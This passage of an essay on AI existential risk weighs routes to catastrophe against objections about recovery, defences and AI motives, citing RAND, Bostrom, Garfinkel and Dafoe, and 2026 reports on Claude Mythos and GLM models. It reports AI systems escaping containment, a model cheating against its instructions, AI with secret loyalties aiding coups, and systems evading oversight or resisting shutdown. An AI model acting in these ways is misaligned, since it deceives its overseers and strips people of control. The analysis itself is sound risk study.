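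Anthropic accepts most of this. Goldstein quotes its view that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Arms control offers a precedent, but those agreements took decades to build, and a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, which he considers perhaps the greatest obstacle.

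The first reactions supported him. Amodei's September essay also urged Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected it within days. President Trump opposes a slowdown as well. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him: "whoever wins AI wins".

Critics also disagree about who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company might gain from an agreement that kept every company in its current position, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

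These objections are strong against a worldwide slowdown but much weaker against the smaller measures. A company can give evaluators access without China's permission, and a state can require audits. The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires far less trust than a joint limit on training. Measures like these would help most against AI takeover, because they make it more likely that someone notices a misbehaving system while people can still shut it down.

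Slowing frontier AI progress would help least against a small group that already has a capable model. It would delay more powerful weapons, but it wouldn't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

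## Testing the premise that the harm would be permanent

AI could cause the worst disaster in history without causing an existential catastrophe. If AI helped kill half of humanity, about four billion people would remain, and most of them would try to rebuild. An argument that the harm would be permanent has to show that intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

Sienicki and Sienicki use Q for the chance that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint after a disaster. The existential risk from disasters is then the chance of a disaster multiplied by 1 − Q.

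If the chance of a disaster is 10% and the chance of recovering from it is 95%, the risk of permanent harm is 0.5%. Better food stores and backup systems might raise the chance of recovery to 99%, which would cut the risk of permanent harm to 0.1%.

Q can mislead if we look at it alone. Suppose 20 out of 100 possible futures contain a disaster, and humanity recovers in 18 of them. Better safeguards then prevent 12 of the recoverable disasters and one of the two permanent ones. Q falls from 90% (18 of 20) to 86% (6 of 7), even though the number of permanent losses has halved.

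### From first failure to permanent outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain that leads from AI to a permanent outcome by way of a disaster:

1. An AI system, or someone using one, begins something hazardous.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe.
6. People fail to preserve or recover what they need.
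7. Humanity reaches a permanent endpoint.

Some steps can happen together, and extinction could happen during the catastrophe rather than after it. Gradual disempowerment involves fewer steps, in which people hand over authority, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it.

An argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and the five routes are weakest in different places.

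| Route | Weakest step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | People fail to stop it | The system has to get past everyone who could shut it down while they still can |
| Destruction by a small group | Recovery fails | Some people would probably survive, and the attackers would struggle to reach them |
| Seizure of power | The harm spreads to most of humanity and lasts | A coup in one country leaves other countries free, and past regimes have fallen |
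| Abrupt collapse | Recovery fails | Nobody is trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose every means of regaining influence | They have years in which to notice and change course |

The best argument that a collapse would last concerns coordination. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together. Engineers can't repair a power grid if they can't communicate, and their communications may not work until someone repairs the grid. This problem could make a collapse much longer and deadlier, but it doesn't explain why small groups of survivors could never reorganise.

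### RAND's study of extinction

The think tank RAND examined the most extreme endpoint in a 2025 report. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three ignored the question of whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to prove this wrong with three familiar dangers:

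- Nuclear war: some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions couldn't hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- Disease: a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.
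- Climate change: warming from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places, even if only near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of them without international monitors stopping it.

The team therefore found extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

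The fourth requirement is especially hard to meet. A disaster that kills most people also stops the power stations and factories that the attacker still needs to find the last survivors. Terrorists would face the same difficulty and might already be dead. Vermeer adds that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which counts heavily against extinction through abrupt collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take over. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control by a similar show of force could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

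This is a good answer to RAND on AI takeover, because the first step is much easier than extinction. But the example shows that a surrender needn't be permanent. Germany lost the Netherlands five years later, after Allied armies attacked from outside. An AI that took over a country would face the same threat unless it controlled the whole world.

The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI needn't limit itself to RAND's three dangers, and that people can't predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. Both points are fair reasons for uncertainty, but they aren't evidence that such a plan exists. The Observatory accepts that its own scenario is speculative.

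### Recovery from very large losses

Scattered populations are one obstacle to extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the few survivors would also have to be unable to support themselves or reproduce, and people would have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it well enough. No disaster in recorded history has come close to wiping out humanity. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. The population took about two centuries to recover, but kingdoms, universities and trade survived.

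Past recoveries don't guarantee that people would recover from a disaster caused by AI. Most Europeans who survived the medieval plague were farmers who didn't depend on electricity, and the plague didn't destroy their tools or fields. A worldwide failure of essential services might leave no unaffected region to send help. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be here to study it if an earlier disaster had killed everyone.

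These are better reasons to expect a slow recovery than no recovery. Survivors would have books, tools and large amounts of metal already mined. They would also know that vaccines, engines and radios are possible, which their inventors did not know beforehand.

Recovery is much harder when someone can prevent it. After the Spanish conquest of Mexico, disease, war and forced labour reduced the indigenous population by perhaps 80 to 90% within about a century. The country's population eventually recovered, but the Aztec state never returned, and Spain ruled for three hundred years. Mexico won its independence in 1821, after Agustín de Iturbide, an officer the colonial government had sent to fight the rebels, joined them.

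### Rulers who no longer need people

Spain depended on officers like Iturbide, who could change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

In the most straightforward version, a head of government or a military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader:

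1. Soldiers: the leader brings in AI-controlled weapons. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd or arrest a parliament, but these systems obey.
2. Officials: AI takes over the work of administrators, police and intelligence officers, who might otherwise resign, leak plans or quietly delay illegal orders.
3. Workers: once AI does most of the work in the economy, a general strike no longer deprives the ruler of food, weapons or tax revenue.

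A leader could replace soldiers and officials long before replacing workers. Replacing the first two groups might be enough to take power, and replacing workers would make it easier to keep.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two other ways to prepare a coup. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later seize power for the person who designed them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons development, and use them to gain power until nobody could resist.

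The misuse argument explains how a small group could take power, but the claim that the group's rule would last forever needs further support. Every earlier tyranny had weaknesses that eventually contributed to its fall, though AI could reduce most of them.

| Weakness of earlier tyrannies | How AI could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die, and their heirs fight or change course | AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, and copies would not age |
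| Generals and officials change sides | The regime would need few of them |
| The public rebels or stops work | AI could identify organisers early, and the economy could run without the strikers |
| Fear and corruption hold back the economy | AI could do research and management without being afraid of the ruler |
| Foreign states defeat the regime | AI could strengthen its defences, but the danger disappears only if no independent rivals remain |

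Past tyrannies are a poor guide to how long a tyranny run with AI would last, because they all needed people to run them. However, depending on AI for almost everything would give the ruler a new weakness. If the systems failed, or if someone altered them, there might be no loyal army or civil service to take their place. The systems would also have to stay obedient indefinitely, through every repair and upgrade. If the misalignment argument is correct and AI is hard to keep obedient, permanent human tyranny is harder to achieve, though the people living under it might only exchange a human ruler for an AI.

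### Will there be chances to intervene?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the objection that people would have many chances to stop a catastrophe. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, develop a fully automated economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could choose differently at each step.

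Several well-known people have made parts of this argument. Pinker's answer to an all-powerful, malevolent computer was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a threat and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of the checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks instead of waiting for permission, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but it would protect people only if they could recognise a dangerous system beforehand and agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open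 letter proposed in 2023.

The criticism of the later checkpoints depends on the definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it is much weaker when applied to less capable AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 showed some of these abilities, but people contained them.

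Another gap in the objection, which doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, is that it shows people will have opportunities to intervene but not that they will use them. In a seizure of power, the person with the authority to intervene may be the one carrying out the coup. In gradual disempowerment, a company that stops replacing its workers may lose business to one that continues. When people notice an engineered disease, it will be too late to stop the infection by shutting down the AI that helped to design it.

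Checkpoints are a good reason to reject the idea that catastrophe is inevitable. They reduce the risk most where the people at the checkpoint can see the danger, can stop it and don't gain by letting it continue.

### Small risks over a long time

Even if people intervene successfully this year, they may have to do so again next year. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask in *AI Survival Stories* whether humanity could oversee powerful, misaligned AI for thousands of years. Every method of oversight can fail, for example because a supervisor misses something or a shutdown switch doesn't work. These risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

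If the chance of catastrophe is p in each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance of getting through one year safely, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n years. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and about 63% over 1,000 years.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, so that surviving one year is no evidence about the next. The total changes a great deal if either assumption is false, even if the first year's risk is still 0.1%.

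| Assumption | Total risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% every year, with independent years | About 63% |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every century | About 18% |
| An even chance that the risk is zero every year or 0.2% every year | About 43% |
| One risk of 0.1% in the first year and none afterwards | 0.1% |

In the third case, each safe year makes it more likely that we live in the world without risk. The last case is the most favourable because humanity faces the danger only once.

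Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall steadily. They accept that AI could improve safety research, but they expect safety to be sometimes ahead of the danger and sometimes behind it as new abilities appear. Enough dangerous periods could destroy humanity even if most years were very safe. They also think that developers with a safe system would be tempted to build a more powerful one, even if that meant giving up some control.

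The argument is strong if companies keep building more powerful AI indefinitely. It is weaker if there is one dangerous transition, after which people either have reliable control or have lost it for good. In that case, the chance of getting through the transition safely matters much more than the number of years that follow.

By the same arithmetic, permanent tyranny is less likely. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 95% chance of falling within 300 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, its annual risk would have to be about 0.07%. If small failures eventually end human oversight of AI, we need a reason to think they wouldn't also end a ruler's control. One possible reason is that a ruler without rivals could stop developing new AI and put all their resources into security, whereas competing companies and countries keep creating new risks for one another.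 Even then, the regime might last for centuries but not forever.

### When recovery is a good answer

The objection that humanity would recover is strong against abrupt collapse. Even if someone causes the shock deliberately, there may be nobody working to keep services broken afterwards, and survivors can try again if their first repairs fail. This is a reason to doubt that the collapse would end humanity's future, but the risk still deserves attention because billions of people might die.

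The objection is also strong against most attacks by small groups, because the attackers would have to reach isolated survivors while their own society fell apart. It would be much weaker if a group released something like mirror life, which could keep spreading without its makers' help. Repeated attacks would also make recovery harder, especially if the AI that made the first one possible remained widely available.

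The chance of rebuilding is little reassurance against AI takeover or entrenched rule, because whoever holds power can prevent it. Seed banks, printed manuals and spare generators would help people rebuild after a collapse, but a hostile AI or a dictator could confiscate them. People under such rule might already have plenty of food and electricity. They would need a way to remove whoever controlled the weapons, which rebuilding an economy wouldn't provide.

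A recoverable disaster might also lead to a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment. After a collapse, frightened people might grant emergency powers to whoever still had working AI. Even if electricity returned within a year, people could be left with a government they could never vote out.

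## Testing the premise that defences are weak

Recovery matters only if people fail to prevent a disaster. They can try to prevent one by changing the AI or the world it acts in.

Some defences apply to the AI itself. They make a model less likely to attempt harm, less able to cause it, or harder for people who would misuse it to reach. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what the models do, and restrict who can use them. Other defences are out in the world and limit the damage whatever the AI does. Software companies fix flaws in their programs, firms that sell custom DNA screen orders, health services distribute vaccines, and hospitals keep backup systems.

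| Route | Defences on the AI | Defences in the world |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Can stop it early, if training works or someone notices a misbehaving system in time | Help somewhat: secure networks and weapons give a hostile system less to seize |
| Destruction by a small group | Help only if the group can't get an equally capable model without safeguards | Help whichever model the group uses |
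| Seizure of power | Help against outsiders, but little against whoever controls the AI | Help only if soldiers, courts and the public can still refuse to cooperate |
| Abrupt collapse | Help to prevent malfunctions and some attacks | Help most: people can isolate failures and switch to backups |
| Gradual disempowerment | Help little: each system does what its owner wants | Help little: there is no attack to stop |

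Safeguards on one model don't protect anyone from another model that lacks them. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of such a model can't monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

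Companies also sometimes fail to apply the safeguards they have. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, according to a reply by Amodei in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't cover the company's contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. Monitoring can also be too slow, as it was in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

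### When both sides get stronger

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of causing a kind of harm with the cost of preventing it. It can change even if both sides increase their investment equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

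Their model of cyberattacks concerns "zero days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (1 − D ÷ N)

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
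|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. Once the defender has found almost all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Similarly, a small army can't guard all of a long border, so an invader can concentrate its forces where the line is thin, but a large enough army can defend the whole border. In 1940, Germany exploited the gap that France's Maginot Line fortifications left along the Belgian border.

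Defenders don't always catch up, however. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, which fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them. If each interceptor hits with probability P, the expected number of missiles that get past them is

A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

If each of a ship's interceptors hits 90% of the time, one missile out of ten gets past ten interceptors, and ten out of 100 get past 100, which is worse for the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding interceptors could ever stop every missile, because at some point the interceptors would get in one another's way.

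If AI strengthens attackers and defenders equally, either side may benefit. Which side benefits depends on whether defenders can cover every weak point and how close they already are to doing so.

### Defending everyone

An attacker can pick the weakest of the many targets that defenders have to protect. Suppose 1,000 water companies each have an independent 99% chance of fixing a flaw in time. The chance that all of them succeed is about 0.004%, and on average ten remain exposed. Attacks on those ten wouldn't end civilisation, because an attack on one company usually harms only its own customers. A single gap is far more dangerous if the damage can spread, or if one successful attack can kill most people.

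The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the second possibility in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to obtain. If anyone could have made them at home, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities.

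Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes and governing itself globally. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group, countries can't reliably cooperate, and some people would cause enormous harm even at great cost to themselves. If someone invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, stopping its use might require watching everyone.

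Bostrom's argument shows what could follow from a black ball, but not that one exists. It supports Nielsen's worry about a "recipe for ruin", and it matters most for destruction by a small group. It also shows a limit of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because investing more in defence does not help against a weapon that no defence can stop.

### What Claude Mythos changed

Cyber security is the best place to test these ideas, because attackers and defenders already use capable AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving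 Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", which means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it.

Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February and held back general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead, but gave many companies time to secure their systems.

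Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. On an index that combined about 15 tests, it was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. Older models were also good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly searched it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which then found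 just one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

The curl result fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that thorough searching eventually leaves attackers with little to find. But curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so we can't assume that ordinary software is close to that point.

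It is also unclear how well AI can attack a well-defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

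### How long defenders have

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

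On some tasks, defenders had less time than that. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while leaving it able to do most of its normal tasks.

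Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which had warned that month that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. He thought it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from malicious people. He is probably right in the long run, but he undervalues a delay of several months. A company that can update its software within days can do much to protect itself in that time, though a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed when the delay ends.

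Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, the defender still has to write a fix and users have to install it, and the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding more flaws may therefore help attackers if defenders can't deliver the fixes quickly.

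Hurrying to fix flaws has its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes outages that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. Still, the agency's case shows that a defence against attacks can cause the kind of failure that the collapse argument describes.

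Cyber security may well favour attackers for some years and defenders after that. Two other assumptions in the model affect how long this shift takes. The first is that no new flaws appear, but programmers who use AI to write more code may also create more flaws. The second is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

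### Why biology may differ

A company can copy a software fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it, transport it and persuade others to take it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Better AI could shorten some of this work, but the design was already the quickest part.

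Attackers have to do physical work too, and they can't buy materials or grow a pathogen as quickly as they can copy a program. This gives defenders opportunities that they don't have in cyber security, such as screening DNA orders. But defenders have to show that their products are safe and may need billions of doses, while attackers need to make only a small amount of something that spreads by itself.

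Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, and it is hard to tell whether their result would apply. A program has a limited number of flaws, and its developers can rewrite it. Nobody knows how many different pathogens could kill people, and the human body can't be rewritten as a program can, so a separate vaccine for each possible threat would never cover every gap.

Defences that work against many diseases at once are more promising. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that detect infection within hours could cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to the immune system could reduce it by another third. Together, these would reduce spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

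Each person with a disease as contagious as measles would infect 15 others without the measures and about 0.8 with them, so the outbreak would shrink. Stopping an outbreak is easier in one respect than protecting 1,000 water companies, because defenders can succeed without protecting every person. But they still need to protect most people, because if the measures worked in only half of the places where people catch the disease, each case would lead to about eight more.

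Buterin's numbers are rough guesses, and most buildings don't have this equipment. He also accepts that his argument doesn't cover mirror life. Installing these defences would make the world much safer from most biological attacks, but today's world remains vulnerable, and a better AI model can't fix that by itself. Failing to stop a biological attack is also worse than failing to stop most cyberattacks, since people can restore a computer from a backup.

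### Will defenders have the same AI?

Many optimists think defences will improve along with the dangers because defenders will have AI too. A July 2026 article in the magazine Persuasion accepts that someone could use AI to design deadly viruses, but asks why others wouldn't use it to develop vaccines rapidly, perhaps even a universal one. It argues that a ban on superintelligence could deprive humanity of the tools it needs against pandemics, asteroids and climate change.

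History offers some support for this optimism. Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) relies on long-run figures for deaths in conflict, which show no clear trend despite enormous changes in technology. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against, but no country has used one in war since 1945, partly because countries fear retaliation. That fear may not deter a group that wants everyone to die.

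Buterin makes the most detailed version of the case in his reply to *AI 2027*, whose darker ending has an AI called Consensus-1 killing nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He thinks the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. Yet it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

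He applies the same reasoning to cyber security. If good tools for finding flaws are available to everyone, developers can find the flaws before they release a program. Also, if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for essential systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the people who fear it think.

Defenders don't have to win outright, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of even partial failure.

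Buterin says his defences would work only under three conditions:

1. Consensus-1 doesn't control the local authorities, human or AI, that are responsible for physical security.
2. It can't hack everyone else's defences and disable them immediately.
3. It doesn't control information so thoroughly that people no longer want to defend themselves.

These conditions make the argument more careful than the usual claim that good AI will beat bad AI, and they also show that giving defenders AI isn't enough.

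Timing matters even if both sides have equally good AI. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour, people still need months to manufacture it. The second-strongest AI can protect a city with air filters only if people install them before the attack.

The defenders' AI may also fall further behind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth itself speeds up, the leader pulls away. Suppose defenders are always six months behind. The leader is then twice as capable as they are if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months. In the worst case, a single breakthrough lets the leader find all the other improvements before anyone else does.

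In an AI takeover, the AI systems used for defence may themselves be misaligned. A company that wants protection from hostile AI has to give its own AI broad access to its networks, which a misaligned system could use to attack the company. Many defenders might also rely on copies of the same model, all with the same hidden fault.

AI systems already break rules while doing security work. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which told the model not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. This is far less serious than a takeover, but it shows that a model can appear to do a security task well while ignoring its instructions. Using AI from several independent developers would reduce the danger if the systems don't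 share faults. Buterin similarly warns against relying on one dominant AI, because nobody could stop it if it were misaligned.

Someone trying to seize power would try to prevent others from having equal access to AI. Open-weight models could help citizens resist, but they would also be available to terrorists. Buterin would deal with the terrorist threat by protecting potential victims instead of watching everyone for potential attackers. That avoids much of the danger of a surveillance state, but it works only against threats that people know how to defend against.

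Giving defenders AI could make gradual disempowerment worse. If attacks happen too fast for people to respond, governments and companies have a good reason to let AI run network security, disease monitoring and eventually the police and the army. People would then lose some of the roles that have made institutions depend on them. Even if the AI systems were obedient and effective, governments and companies would struggle to hand the work back to people without becoming vulnerable again.

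The objection is therefore strongest against destruction by a small group, especially by hacking, where defenders can quickly copy whatever works. It also weakens the case for abrupt collapse, as long as the defences don't all fail together. It works against AI takeover only if at least some powerful AI systems are trustworthy, which is false if the misalignment argument is correct.

### Safe because of weak AI

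Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 covering the period up to mid-July. According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

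AI's limited capability is a good reason to feel safe for now. But if AI becomes more capable while the safeguards stay the same, the main reason for METR's agreement will disappear. Developers would then have to show that their models are trustworthy or that their safeguards work on untrustworthy models.

They may not have long to do it if Anthropic's models keep improving at the pace METR measured in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. A researcher at Redwood Research was unsure whether current assessment methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

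The low rating therefore isn't independent evidence that defences are strong. It was low largely because AI still lacked certain abilities in July 2026. Someone who argues that AI will soon stop improving can reasonably expect the risk from misalignment to stay low, but someone who expects rapid progress can't rely on the rating. It also doesn't cover misuse by hackers, who can already download a capable model and remove its safeguards.

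## Sorting the objections that answer only one argument

Some objections to AI catastrophe can be completely right and still leave most of the routes as likely as before. Four are especially common:

- AI has no drive to dominate anyone, and training makes it behave well (an objection to AI takeover).
- Few people want mass death, and fewer still could cause it (an objection to destruction by a small group).
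- Rival powers, courts and disobedient officials would stop anyone who tried to take control (an objection to seizure of power).
- People will keep their work, property and votes, so institutions will go on serving them (an objection to gradual disempowerment).

Abrupt collapse isn't on the list because the main objection to it is that societies would recover.

### Would AI want to dominate anyone?

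Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, and he also thinks that stories of AI doom confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a letter of September 2026, summarised in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he criticises the assumption behind the paperclip maximiser that a highly capable system would pursue one goal and ignore everything else.

A stronger form of the objection is that people compete for status and power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas companies train AI models to be useful and try to correct the ones that misbehave. On this view, the idea of a machine that wants to rule us comes from films, not from the technology. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says much the same in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, where he ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside that of an alien landing.

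This objection contradicts the third premise of the AI takeover argument, that some deployed systems will have goals their makers did not intend and will seek power to achieve them. It does not answer the misuse argument, and both men seem to accept this. Kaplan calls biological warfare a real existential risk, and Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI doesn't need a lust for power to seek it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two ways of resisting this reply. One is that a moderate amount of power is often enough, since conquering humanity would take great effort and a specialised plan might achieve the goal with less. They answer that this depends on the goal. More power always helps with a goal like "maximise pleasure", which has no limit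 in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight", which has a natural stopping point. A system that could do many things at once might also seek power while following the specialised plan, just as people drink water and look after their health in other ways.

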